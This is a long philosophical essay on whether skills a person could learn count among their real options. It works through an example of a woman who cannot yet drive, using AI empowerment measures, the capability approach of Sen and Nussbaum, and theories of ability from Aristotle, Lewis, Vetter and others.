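# Whether Skills a Person Could Learn Count Among Their Real Options

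## The question and the ideas it rests on

A person can do some things now and could do others after learning a new skill. Anyone measuring how much a person can do has to decide whether the second group counts among the person's options before the learning has happened. An option here is something a person can bring about by choosing to, under stated conditions and by a stated date. A learnable skill is one the person lacks now but could acquire through practice, instruction or both.

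Suppose Mara cannot drive, lives where no bus runs, and is too far from the city to walk there. Twenty weeks of lessons would give her an 80% chance of getting a licence. Is driving to the city among her options today?

Part of the puzzle goes away once the option has a date. Mara plainly can't drive to the city this afternoon, but she can start working toward driving there by next summer if she books a lesson this morning, though she may fail the test. The remaining dispute is whether she already has that later option, given how long and uncertain the path to it is. Ordinary usage supports both answers. If an employer asks whether Mara can drive, the correct answer is "no". If she complains to a friend that she can't get to the city, the friend might answer that of course she could, if she took lessons.

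Now suppose Mara has an AI assistant that can teach her to drive or drive her itself, and its instructions are to increase her options. Its choice depends on how it counts those options, even if nothing about Mara changes. If it counts the places she can reach this week, it drives her, because a lift adds many places and lessons won't add any by then. If it counts what she could do on her own by next summer, it has a reason to start teaching her. If it counts anything she could learn as something she can already do, the city is already one of her options, and the assistant may well do neither.

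### Empowerment

AI researchers have a family of measures, called empowerment, of how much a person's choices can affect what happens. *Empowerment*, an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), starts from the idea that it is good to be prepared and to keep one's options open. Most people, for example, would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) gave the first formal version in *Empowerment*. They wanted a single measure that would suit any organism or robot. One of their examples was the board game Othello, where players do better on average when they have more moves available. Counting moves is too crude, though, because different actions can have the same result, and a single action can have several possible results. So they used channel capacity, a quantity from information theory.

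A sender picks a signal, and a receiver reads something that may or may not match it. The mutual information between the two is the average number of bits by which the reading narrows down what the sender picked. Capacity is the highest value that mutual information can reach over all the ways the sender might mix the signals. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent's actions in the sender's place, and what the agent senses some steps later in the receiver's:

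$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S) - H(S \mid A) \right]$$

Here $A$ is the action (or sequence of actions), $S$ is the later state, $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each action, and $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is large when many different states might follow. The second subtracts the uncertainty about the later state that remains after the agent chooses.

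Say that on a free morning Mara can stay in the house, weed the garden, walk to the neighbour's or walk to the village shop. Each of these four actions leads for certain to a different outcome, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$. $H(S)$ is largest when all four outcomes are equally likely, and then it equals $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the path to the shop floods and that walk now ends back at the house, the four actions lead to only three outcomes, and she has $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If dice decided where she ended up whatever she chose, she would have zero bits, even though her mornings would still vary.

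Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment depends on what Mara could do, not on what she does. She keeps her 2 bits even if she spends every morning in the garden. Empowerment also depends on which outcomes the measurer treats as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand, which is one outcome for someone who looks only at the page but two for someone who feels which hand moved. Similarly, driving to the city and riding there as a passenger are one outcome for Mara if only her location counts, but two if it matters who drove.

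### Horizon and discount factor

The horizon sets how far ahead to look. In the original definition, the agent commits to a sequence of $n$ actions, and empowerment depends on the state after the last one. The first demonstration, as Salge and colleagues recount it, put an agent in a grid maze with five actions (a move in each of four directions, or staying put). A horizon of five steps then gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares on which they can end. A corridor square two moves from a junction has the same empowerment as any other stretch of corridor at a horizon of one step, but not at five.

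Driving lessons won't change where Mara can go within a week, but they might change where she can go within a year, provided the model used to measure her options allows her to learn.

A horizon alone gives equal weight to every week inside it and ignores everything afterward. Many formulas therefore use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a result once for each step of delay. If each step is a week and only the trip to the city counts, an 80% chance of making that trip twenty weeks from now has a value of $0.8 \times 0.99^{20}$, or about 0.65, at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.9, the value is about 0.10. At exactly 1, delay doesn't reduce the value, and a measure of this kind is the probability of making the trip within the horizon, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based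 Human Power*.

The factor can also work as a soft horizon. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a paper on training assistants by empowerment, uses it to choose at random how far ahead to look. The average is 10 steps at a factor of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. If each step is a week, a skill that takes twenty weeks of lessons gets little weight at 0.9 but keeps most of its weight at 0.99.

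### Why not find out what Mara wants?

The assistant might avoid this question by working out her goal. It would drive her if she wants to see her sister on Saturday, or teach her if she has always wished she could drive. In much work on AI assistants, the assistant infers a person's goal from their behavior and then helps them achieve it.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, would rather not rely on it. People's goals change. Behaviour often fits several goals equally well, so that watching someone for longer need not identify the right one, and forecasts of what they will want next stay uncertain. Their assistant accordingly holds no belief about which goal a person actually has. It works from a range of goals the person might have and a model of how people act given a goal, and it tries to keep many of those goals within reach. (The formula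 they use for this differs from channel capacity, because it refers to goals directly.)

Aiming at human power may also be safer, because an assistant that pursues a wrong guess about what people want may take power away from them in the process, while one that aims at human power always has a reason not to. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, conclude only that such an objective "might" be beneficial and safer than one built directly on utility. The 2026 paper treats it as a working hypothesis that an assistant with no idea of anyone's goals could be useful as well as safe.

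At least one programming experiment offers encouraging evidence of usefulness. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common problem in which a programmer accepts a large block of code from an assistant, then has to repair the part that rested on a wrong assumption. The assistant could ask what the programmer means, but that would interrupt them. So the researchers used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of human-written code was, and trained an assistant to write the predictable stretch and stop where the next choice was open. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

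Eighteen people is a small sample, though the preference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.015$). The bigger limitation for Mara's case is that the figures concern code people accepted and kept, so they don't show whether anyone became better or worse at writing it alone. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares the empowering assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions instead of prescribing how things should turn out. But although both are called empowerment, parents do much of this by teaching, while the coding assistant types the boring parts itself.

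A measure that leaves out goals altogether can reward worthless influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising channel capacity can prefer an interface with broad control over things that matter to no goal, even when the alternative would let the person attain every goal they might hold. If Mara had a panel of ten lamps with a switch for each, she would control $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns of light, or 10 bits, whereas adding the city to her four morning outcomes only takes her from 2 bits to 2.32. The researchers do not claim that any of the measures they compare, including the goal-based one, is a safe objective by itself.

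An assistant that doesn't estimate what Mara wants relies more on its count of what she can do. If that count is wrong about her driving, the assistant has no estimate of her wishes to check it against.

### Functionings and capabilities

Economists and philosophers had already been arguing for two decades about how to count what people can do when the first empowerment formula appeared. Amartya Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, objected to judging how well people live by what they own. A rich man with a parasitic disease may eat more than his poorer neighbour and still be worse nourished. Sen proposed looking instead at functionings and capabilities, an idea now called the capability approach. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or moving about, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning.

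The standard illustration is the contrast between fasting and starving. Two people may eat equally little and lose the same weight, but the one who is fasting could eat and chooses not to, while the one who is starving has no such choice. Their capability to be nourished is therefore very different.

A person can have a capability in this sense without using it. In standard consumer theory, a shopper who loses every alternative except the one she was going to buy anyway is no worse off. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, replies that it is plainly wrong to infer from this that her freedom hasn't shrunk. How much freedom she has is a separate question from how much it matters to her well-being. So it makes sense to ask whether Mara could visit the city even if she never wants to.

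The same lecture has an example close to Mara's situation. Two people own identical bicycles, but one of them is disabled, so their ability to get about may differ greatly. Owning something does not determine what a person can do with it, and Mara would still be stuck at home if somebody gave her a car tomorrow. But her obstacle differs from the disabled owner's because lessons would probably remove it, and the bicycle example does not cover obstacles of that kind.

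Nor does the usual definition. Capabilities, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) write in *The Capability Approach*, are the doings and beings that people can achieve "if they so choose", and travelling is among their examples. If Mara chooses today to drive to the city, she fails. If she chooses today to learn, she will probably be able to drive there in twenty weeks. The phrase fits both readings. (Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who developed the approach alongside Sen, separates untrained powers from trained ones.)

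The capability approach also differs from empowerment in how it treats the lamps. For Sen, deciding which functionings to list is a value judgement, and operating ten lamp switches would presumably not be listed. Empowerment is measured as channel capacity, which involves no such judgement, so a researcher can compute it without deciding what a good life contains, but it can also rate the lamps above the city. Both approaches must still decide whether to count skills a person could learn.

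### Three possible answers

One answer is to count learnable skills fully. Mara's list of options then includes driving to the city today, just as if she held a licence. The argument for this is that she could learn to drive, knows that she could, and is free to decide whether to do it. The difficulty is that hardly anything would be excluded. Most adults could learn Finnish or the cello given enough years, and a measure that credits them with both would treat a cellist and someone who has never touched the instrument as equally able to play it.

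The opposite answer is not to count learnable skills at all, so the trip adds nothing to Mara's options until she passes her test. This fits her situation this morning well enough, but it treats her the same as a neighbour whose eyesight permanently rules out a licence. It would still treat them the same in week nineteen, when Mara is driving competently beside her instructor.

The remaining possibility is to give the skills Mara could learn some weight, but less than the skills she already has. This puts her above her neighbour and below a licensed driver, which is where most people would put her. But then somebody has to choose the weight. The calculations above gave 0.65 with one discount factor and 0.10 with another, and they allowed only for delay and the chance of failing. They left out the price of the lessons, the evenings she would spend on them, and the possibility that she would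 hate them.

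## What the capability approach says about untrained powers

Martha Nussbaum's version of the capability approach is well suited to the example of Mara's driving because it sorts capabilities by how far a person has developed them. *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum 2011) distinguishes three levels. A basic capability is an inborn power that makes later training possible. An internal capability is a trait or skill the person has developed. A combined capability is an internal capability plus circumstances that let the person use it. This is the real opportunity that Sen and others usually mean by "capability".

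Nussbaum's main example is Vasanti, a woman in her thirties in the Indian state of Gujarat who left an abusive husband and supported herself by finishing saris. Her sewing skill, political skill and new self-confidence are internal capabilities. How much she could earn by sewing also depended on having the machines, and her brothers lent her the money for one.

Nussbaum separates the upper two levels because a society can fail people at either one. Many countries teach people to argue about politics and then repress them when they speak, so these people have the internal capability but not the combined one. Elsewhere anyone may criticise the government, but many people have never learned to think critically or speak in public. Some Indian states, she writes, are open to all who want to take part but terrible at providing the schooling and health care that would enable them to. People who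 missed out on these have neither the internal nor the combined capability, although the society "had done at least some things right". Mara is in a similar position. She can't drive, even though the roads are open to her and no law stops her from taking the test.

### Aristotle's grammarian

This way of sorting abilities is very old. Nussbaum lists Aristotle among the influences on the capability approach, and Robeyns and Byskov also trace parts of it to him, citing works including her essay on his politics, *Nature, Function, and Capability* (Nussbaum, 1988). *De Anima*, Aristotle's work on the soul, contains a close match to her levels. In Book II, chapter 5, he asks what it means to say that someone knows something.

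Aristotle distinguishes three ways of being a knower. Someone who has never studied grammar is a knower in the weak sense that human beings can acquire knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because he can use his knowledge whenever he likes unless something external prevents him. A third person, who is thinking right now about a particular letter A, is exercising the knowledge. The first two both know only potentially, but in different ways, because the untrained person would first have to change by learning.

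The beginner's potential corresponds to what Nussbaum calls a basic capability, the grammarian's trained ability to an internal capability, and the thinking itself to a functioning. Aristotle's condition that no outside obstacle interferes marks the difference between an internal capability and a combined one.

Both schemes leave a wide range of cases between the untrained power and the trained one. A newborn baby and an adult who has never studied grammar are both potential grammarians in the weak sense. Near the end of the chapter, Aristotle notes that people say a boy can be a general in one sense, and a man who is old enough can be one in another. He means this to illustrate the same distinction, but a man of the right age may never have studied war. Mara is like that man, because she is old enough and fit enough to drive, unlike a child, but has never had a lesson.

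### Where Mara's driving falls

In *Health and capabilities*, Tengland (2019) distinguishes two kinds of ability. Some, such as walking, gripping, seeing and reasoning, develop without special training. Others, which he calls competences, usually need it, such as riding a bicycle or operating a bulldozer. Competences depend on the simpler abilities, so someone who knows how to cycle can't do it with a fractured wrist.

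Driving is a competence. Mara has the simpler abilities it requires and some competences she acquired for other reasons, such as reading road signs. She therefore has much more than an inborn power to drive, but she lacks the internal capability, and Nussbaum has no level between the two.

Nussbaum concedes that the lowest level is an idealisation. A mother's nutrition affects a child's powers before birth, so even with a newborn, she writes, we are already dealing with very early internal capabilities. This is even more true of a grown woman. Mara's readiness for lessons consists mostly of internal capabilities she developed over decades for other purposes, and she lacks the one that would make her a driver. Each of these capabilities can be described in Nussbaum's terms, but there is no term for being ready to learn a particular skill.

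The word "basic" makes this harder to see. Robeyns (2014), in *Unpacking functionings and capabilities, part 1*, complains that Sen had already used it for what people need to survive or to escape severe deprivation, and that political philosophers use it in a third sense. She suggests "inborn" instead. That would avoid confusion with Sen's usage but fit Mara even less well, since much of what prepares her for driving isn't inborn.

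Perhaps the best reply is to keep the word "basic" and say what the capability is basic to. The development scholar Des Gasper (2002), in *Is Sen's Capability Approach an Adequate Basis for Considering Human Development?*, makes this point against Nussbaum's label, and Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, notes that a capability can be basic relative to the more specific ones that build on it. A commenter on Robeyns's post proposed something similar for schools, where "basic" would cover whatever children have when they start school. For driving, it would cover whatever Mara brings to her first lesson, whether she was born with it or learned it last year. This supplies the missing level, but it also means that "basic" no longer names one stage of human development, because every skill has its own starting point.

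### Driving and learning to drive

Under Nussbaum's definition, driving is not yet a real opportunity for Mara. Tengland states the rule that excludes it: a person lacks a capability if she has too little of even one factor it requires, and Mara lacks the skill.

But learning is also something people do. Mara already has the abilities she needs to take driving lessons. If she also has an instructor, some money and free evenings, taking lessons is one of her combined capabilities today. Similarly, Nussbaum says in a lecture also called *Creating Capabilities* that Vasanti can enrol in classes run by SEWA, a women's organisation, where she will learn to read and write. Vasanti can attend these classes before she can read. A woman who can't read and lives in a village without such classes doesn't have even the capability to take lessons.

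The approach therefore supports counting access to driving lessons among Mara's real options, but not driving itself. This separates her from the neighbour who could never get a licence, without counting driving as an option for either of them, and from an equally able woman who lives too far from any instructor. By week nineteen Mara has most of the internal capability, and a measurer can record that progress too because, as Tengland notes, most kinds of capability come in degrees.

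There is a catch in the phrase "being able to learn to drive". Mara decides whether to turn up for lessons, but she doesn't decide whether she passes the test. Taking lessons is safely within her power, while learning to drive carries the 80% chance of success. Someone who lists only the lessons avoids a difficult judgement about that chance but also leaves out the reason for taking them. (Whether being able to learn something is itself a way of being able to do it is a question for theories of ability.)

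If it only matters that Mara reaches the city, and not who drives, a lift from her assistant is enough. Nussbaum holds that nobody can have a combined capability without the matching internal capability, but Mara has the internal capabilities needed to ride in a car.

But a lift may be less dependable. Nussbaum adopts the idea, from the political theorists Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, that people should be able to count on a capability in the future. Vasanti's brothers could have called in their loan at any time, and her opportunities became more secure when she replaced it with one from SEWA. Similarly, Mara can reach the city by lift only as long as someone is willing to drive her.

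### Achievable by when?

Sen's definition is looser than Nussbaum's. He defines a person's capability as the set of combinations of functionings that she can achieve, from which she can choose one. He doesn't say by when she must be able to achieve them.

Two readers have filled that gap differently. Brune takes the set to contain what a person could realise at a particular time, which excludes Mara's driving. Gasper (2006), in *What is the Capability Approach?*, observes that the concept "lacks an explicit time-dimension" and that, when it concerns a person's own well-being, it implicitly covers the rest of her life. On his reading, the skill of driving counts as part of some of the lives open to Mara.

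Gasper's reading fits the examples better. He points out that the most central capabilities concern health and what people gain through education, both of which depend on long processes. But a lifetime is a very long horizon. Gasper quotes the economists Andrea Brandolini and Giovanni D'Alessio, who note that a measurer who looks ahead at all has to consider how probable a combination is as well as whether it is possible. The measurer also has to choose a horizon, which might differ between functionings, such as a year for driving and decades for health.

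Because Sen counts combinations, his definition deals with part of the worry about Finnish and the cello. Mara's set may include a life in which she learns to drive and another in which she takes up the cello. It probably doesn't include one in which she masters both, becomes fluent in Finnish and keeps her evenings free. The skills she could learn separately therefore don't all count together, and the definition takes into account the time that lessons take. Over a lifetime, though, the set still barely distinguishes the cellist from the beginner, since both could go on to lead lives that include playing the cello.

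It is also hard to find out what is in the set. Gasper quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen on a science teacher who might have stuck with physics or tried acting. The teacher doesn't know how those lives would have gone, and Cohen doubts that there is always a definite answer. An unlearned skill raises the same doubt, because the evidence would come from an attempt that nobody has made. Gasper responds that measurers must simplify, for instance by considering a standard person instead of the actual one. Mara's 80% would have to be that kind of simplification, perhaps the pass rate among learners who resemble her.

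### Potentials, skills and options

Gasper thinks much of the confusion comes from using "capability" for three things, which he labels by letter. P-capabilities are inborn potentials. S-capabilities are skills, as when an employer asks what an applicant is capable of. O-capabilities are options, the outcomes a person can attain given her abilities and surroundings. These correspond closely to Nussbaum's basic, internal and combined capabilities, but Gasper's names are harder to misread.

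Gasper gives good examples of the confusion the word "capability" can cause. The United Nations' 1996 *Human Development Report* refers to "such capabilities as health, knowledge, self-respect". He objects that in ordinary language health is a state and knowledge is closer to a skill, while the reports define a capability as a set of opportunities. A later report defines development as enlarging people's choices "by expanding human functionings and capabilities". Expanding capabilities is the same as enlarging choices if capabilities are options, but if they are skills, the definition makes a substantive claim about how to give people more choices, and that claim is sometimes false. In Brune's example, a skilled bricklayer in a Manila slum can do little with his skill if he can get only plastic sheeting and corrugated metal.

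The letters are useful in Mara's case because a lift adds to her options, while lessons add to her skill. An assistant told only to "increase Mara's capabilities" could follow that instruction either way.

The letters don't settle when an option counts as attainable. Gasper asks what someone measuring a person's options should assume about her ability to notice an opportunity, make up her mind and act on it. Suppose Mara has never heard of the driving school in the next valley, or is sure she would be a hopeless driver. Lessons are available to her in one sense, but not if an option must be one she knows about and believes she could use. A short conversation about the school or her doubts might expand her options more than a new road would.

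### The claim to have one's powers developed

Nussbaum also uses these levels to argue about what people are owed. She starts, in the lecture, from the idea that human abilities "exert a moral claim that they should be developed". Nobody is indignant when a turtle leads a merely animal life, but people see waste and tragedy when a person's powers of thought and action never get the support they need. Adam Smith similarly described people denied an education as "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of human nature.

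If Nussbaum is right about this, there is a strong reason not to count learnable skills in full. Vasanti has the power to learn to read. If that already counted as being able to read, she would be missing nothing, and nobody would have any reason to offer her a class. A person can have a claim to have a power developed only if the undeveloped power is worth less than the developed one. Learnable skills could still count in part, since Vasanti would still be worse off than someone who can read.

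Nussbaum doesn't extend the claim to every skill that people could learn. She imagines a child who was never taught to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. The capacity is probably grounded in human nature, but no one would call the child deformed for lacking it, because it isn't very important. People also have a capacity for cruelty, and a child whose upbringing leaves it undeveloped has lost nothing that anyone should restore. Nussbaum argues that human nature shows what people could become, but that we need a separate value judgement to decide which of those things a society should support. Her own judgement is that everyone should have ten central capabilities, each up to some threshold.

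Driving isn't on the list. The nearest entry is being able to move freely from place to place, which she groups with security against assault. If we read that entry generously enough to cover a village without a bus, Mara may have a claim to some means of getting about, which either driving lessons or a bus route would satisfy.

Her case is stronger if driving would open up other things. Wolff and de-Shalit call a functioning "fertile" when it tends to promote other capabilities, and Nussbaum gives access to credit as an example from Vasanti's life. Where there is no bus, driving could bring a job, a doctor and visits to family within reach, but in a city centre with good trams it might bring very little. So driving could deserve support in one place but not in another, even for two people who would find it equally easy to learn.

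An unmet need for training doesn't always give someone a claim on others, either. Gasper cites the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash, who observed that what people are free to do depends partly on capacities they have built up through their own efforts. If Mara's parents had paid for a full course of lessons and she had skipped them to go fishing, she would be just as unable to drive, but her complaint would be weaker. In *Capabilitarianism* (2016), Robeyns argues that a welfare state with generous benefits may even legitimately demand that citizens try to master certain skills, such as reading and writing.

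Nussbaum's threshold also conflicts with a natural way of weighting learnable skills, which is to multiply the value of each skill by the chance of learning it. An assistant that did this would teach Mara, who has an 80% chance of passing the driving test, before a cousin who has a 40% chance with the same lessons. Nussbaum insists that innate talent should not earn anyone better treatment, and that people who need more help to reach the threshold should get more. On her view, the slower learner should get the extra hours for a central capability such as literacy, but her theory doesn't clearly require this for driving, which is at best a means to a central capability.

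### Is the scheme static?

Several critics say that the approach describes what people can do at one moment and neglects how they come to be able to do more. Gasper reports that Ananta Giri and Raff Carmen make this charge against Sen. Brune makes a version of it against a well-known diagram by Robeyns, in which a person's circumstances convert her resources into a set of capabilities, from which she chooses. Robeyns herself labels the diagram non-dynamic. Brune objects that it makes people seem to choose from a fixed set of opportunities, when their choices often change the set. Someone who uses a simple ability may develop a more advanced one and so gain new choices.

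Brune's best evidence is learning by doing. People learn to read, swim or cycle by reading, swimming and cycling, badly at first. For skills like these, the functioning comes before the full capability as well as after it. Nussbaum wants to promote capabilities without promoting functionings, so as not to force a way of life on anyone. Brune thinks learning by doing undermines this attempt.

Nussbaum gives part of an answer. She calls internal capabilities "not fixed, but fluid and dynamic", and says the line between internal and combined capabilities isn't sharp, because people typically acquire a skill through some kind of functioning and may lose it if they have no opportunity to function. When another commenter, thinking of unequal childhoods, asked whether the scheme ignores a person's history, Robeyns replied more generally that the approach is a toolbox. An analyst can use it crudely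 or can trace how someone's upbringing shaped her internal capabilities, though this makes the analysis more complicated.

That is a fair defence of the concepts, since Nussbaum's three levels can be used to assess Mara today and again in twenty weeks. But the two assessments don't show which of today's choices would lead to the second result, and an assistant needs to know that when deciding whether to offer a lesson. This requires an account of how practice changes skill, which the capability approach doesn't supply.

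The account would also have to cover the loss of skills. Brune cites research on adults who learned to read and write and then lost much of the skill through lack of practice. If Mara passes her driving test and then doesn't drive for fifteen years, she will still have a licence, but she may need lessons again before she can safely drive to the city.

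## Whether being able to learn something is a way of being able to do it

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis says that an ape can't speak Finnish but that he can. A few lines later he tells readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter, because he can't speak Finnish.

Lewis means both that he can speak Finnish and that he can't. On his account, saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts those are. Lewis's larynx and nervous system would allow him to speak Finnish, whereas an ape's would not. But his speaking Finnish is incompatible with a longer list of facts that includes his lack of training. Whether he can speak Finnish therefore depends on which facts are considered, even if nothing about him changes.

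Mara's driving works the same way. She can drive given only her eyesight, limbs and age, but not given her lack of lessons as well. Her neighbour can't drive given either set of facts, because the neighbour's eyesight permanently rules out a licence.

Lewis thinks both lists are reasonable, but a speaker has to use the same one throughout an argument. Suppose someone argues that Mara can drive because she could learn, and that she therefore doesn't need a lift, since people who can drive don't need one. They ignore her lack of lessons when they say she can drive, but only people who have already had lessons can do without a lift.

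Garrett and Joaquin's *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2026) opens a journal issue marking fifty years of Lewis's paper. In that issue, Garrett objects that compatibility is too weak. Never having learnt Finnish doesn't logically rule out speaking it, since waking up fluent involves no contradiction. "Compatible" would have to mean something narrower, such as compatible given how people actually acquire languages. Garrett also quotes James Van Cleve's complaint about a man menaced by a crocodile. The man can escape relative to some facts but not others, and Lewis's theory provides no further answer. Mara's assistant has a milder form of this problem, because it has to act on one list or the other.

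### A tennis player without a racquet

Philosophers often distinguish general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, she has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability.

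Mara lacks both. She couldn't drive even if somebody put her in the driver's seat of a fuelled car on an empty road. She is the reverse of another figure in the encyclopedia, a retired ski instructor who is no longer physically able to ski but arguably still knows how to and could teach it.

She may have the opportunity, though. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, takes up J. L. Austin's observation that "can" sometimes means that someone has an ability, sometimes only that they have a chance to act, and sometimes both. A student can take an exam once a year even if she knows nothing about the subject. In the same sense, Mara can take the driving test as soon as the test centre will accept her booking.

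Kittle adds that general abilities differ in the range of circumstances they cover. He imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards while listening to music. One needs a particular song, another needs heavy metal, a third needs classical music, and the fourth can use any music. They keep these abilities when nothing is playing, so the difference between them isn't one of opportunity. Mara's ability to drive will probably cover more circumstances as she learns. In week nineteen she can drive in daylight with her instructor beside her, but perhaps not alone on an icy night. There may be no single day on which she acquires the general ability to drive.

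The distinction between general and specific abilities applies to learning too. Mara already has the general ability to learn to drive, and on a day when an instructor is free, she also has the specific ability to begin.

### How long can trying last?

The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis:

*A person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.*

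If Mara tried to drive to the city this afternoon, she would stall the car or hit the gatepost, so she isn't able to drive there. But the analysis doesn't limit how long trying may last. If trying can include twenty weeks of lessons, she would probably succeed.

It does sound odd to call a first lesson on the clutch "trying to drive to the city". A revised version by Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids this problem. On their view, a person is able to do something if some other action is practically available to her and, if she tries that action, she does the thing in question. Mara could try to complete a course of lessons and then make the trip. The twenty weeks are then part of the action she tries, which leaves open whether such a long action is practically available to her.

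The word "would" is a further difficulty, because Mara has only an 80% chance of passing. Even a good golfer sometimes tries an easy putt and misses, but most people would still say that she had the ability to make putts like that one.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, replaces the single conditional with a proportion. On her success view, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. A hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime therefore doesn't have the ability to hit it. This proportion differs from a person's track record, because it exists even for someone like Mara, who has never tried. The pass rate among similar learners is evidence of how high her proportion is.

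Jaster defines a situation as a world "at a certain stretch of time", and whether Mara counts as having the ability depends on how long that stretch is. Her success rate is close to zero across possible afternoons, but it may be 80% across possible half-years, which would be more than enough for a darts player to count as having the ability. Long stretches are also needed for cases other than learning. One of Jaster's own examples is an engineer with the ability to construct a super-efficient engine, which takes longer than an afternoon.

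A longer period helps Mara only if her skill can change during it. On the success view, as on Lewis's, the context determines which facts stay the same across the situations. If she lacks the skill throughout each situation, she fails in week twenty just as she does today, but if she lacks it only at the start, she can learn it along the way.

It also matters how long she has to keep intending to drive. Suppose a hundred people like Mara start lessons. Sixty pass, fifteen finish the course and fail, and twenty-five give up. The success rate is 60% among everyone who started with the intention, and 80% among the seventy-five who kept it to the end. The two figures would hardly differ for a tennis serve, because few people change their minds halfway through one.

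### Potentials for potentials

In *Potentiality and Possibility*, Barbara Vetter (2010) uses "potentiality" to mean a property of an individual thing that concerns what it can do, such as a vase's fragility or a person's ability to read English. Neither Vetter nor her desk can play the violin, but she can learn to and the desk can't. She therefore has a potentiality to acquire the potentiality to play, which she calls an iterated potentiality.

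On her definition, something has a one-step potentiality for an outcome if it has a potentiality for that outcome directly. It has a two-step potentiality if it has a potentiality to give itself or something else a one-step potentiality for that outcome, and so on without limit. Mara has a two-step potentiality to drive. If she first had to learn the only language her instructor spoke, it would be a three-step one. In *Potentiality*, Giannini and Tugby (2020) explain the same idea with Finnish, which a person may have no potentiality to speak but a potentiality to learn. The distinction gives Lewis's two answers separate names, which avoids saying that he both can and can't speak Finnish.

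The word "something" is in the definition because the potentiality at the next step may belong to someone else. A violin teacher has an iterated potentiality for her students' playing, and a driving instructor has one for Mara's driving. Vetter also allows things to have potentialities jointly, as a key and a door together have the potentiality for the key to open the door. Mara's potentiality to learn from this particular instructor is similar. She would lose it if the instructor retired, even though she herself would not have changed.

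Allowing more time doesn't change this classification, because Vetter counts the steps and not how long they take. Learning to work an unfamiliar door latch takes a minute and learning the cello takes years, but either can be a two-step potentiality. The number of steps distinguishes a learnable skill from one a person already has, but it doesn't measure how long the skill would take to learn.

### Able to become able

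The argument against counting Mara as a driver is that being able to become able to drive isn't being able to drive. If it were, the same reasoning would apply to longer chains. A newborn can become a schoolchild, who can become a medical student, who can become a surgeon, but no newborn is able to perform surgery. Philosophers often accept a similar inference about possibility in the widest sense, that whatever could have been possible is possible. Vetter doesn't accept it for potentiality. On her view, things have iterated potentialities for far more than they have plain potentialities for.

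The reply is that "learn to drive, then drive to the city" is an action, and it is open to Mara now. It takes a long time, but so do many things people can do, and many involve learning something on the way. A cook who has never made a soufflé may be able to serve one tonight if she reads the recipe this afternoon. Jaster's engineer presumably has to work out part of the design before she builds the engine, but it would be strange to say that she can't build it and can only become able to.

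Both sides are right, but about different dates. Suppose it is the first week of January. If Mara takes lessons until late May and drives to the city on 1 June, she will have driven there by 1 June. So if this long action is open to her, driving there by 1 June is open to her too. It doesn't follow that driving there today is open to her, because no way of carrying out the long action has her driving there today.

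A full statement of what someone can do therefore needs two dates, one for when she has the option and one for when she would carry it out. In January, Mara is able to drive to the city by June. In January, she isn't able to drive there in January. Being able to learn to drive is a way of being able, now, to drive later. It isn't a way of being able to drive now. (Her chance of passing the test still has to go alongside the dates.)

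The second date also settles much of what Lewis left to context. If the trip is this afternoon, Mara's lack of training will last until then whatever she does, so it is one of the facts that limit her. If the trip is in June, she can do something about it before then, whereas the neighbour can't change his eyesight by either date.

Dated options can also expire. To take the full twenty-week course and drive by 1 June, Mara must start lessons by 12 January. If she doesn't, she loses that option, even though nobody has taken anything away from her. An undated entry such as "could learn to drive" would be the same before and after 12 January.

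Suppose, finally, that Mara will never book a lesson. That isn't enough to show that she can't drive in June, even though her driving then is incompatible with it. Lewis calls it fatalist to infer that someone can't do something from the fact that they won't. He argues that facts about the future don't count when we ask what someone can do in any ordinary sense, because otherwise people could do only what they were going to do anyway.

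### Whether she can keep practising

Sometimes, though, the reason a person won't try does make her unable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case by Keith Lehrer (1968) that has become a standard objection to the conditional analysis. Someone offers Lehrer a bowl of candy containing small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He meets the analysis's condition for being able to take one, because he would have taken one if he had chosen to. But he can't bring himself to choose that, and he is "utterly unable to touch one".

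Jaster's example of a coma patient has the same structure. If the patient intended to raise her arm, she would have to be awake, and then she would raise it. It doesn't follow that she can raise it while she is in the coma.

Now suppose Mara was once in a bad crash and panics whenever she sits behind a wheel. It may still be true that she would pass if she took twenty weeks of lessons. But she can't get through the first one, and moving the date from June to September won't help by itself. Learning to manage the panic first would help, if she could do it, but it would add a step and probably some months.

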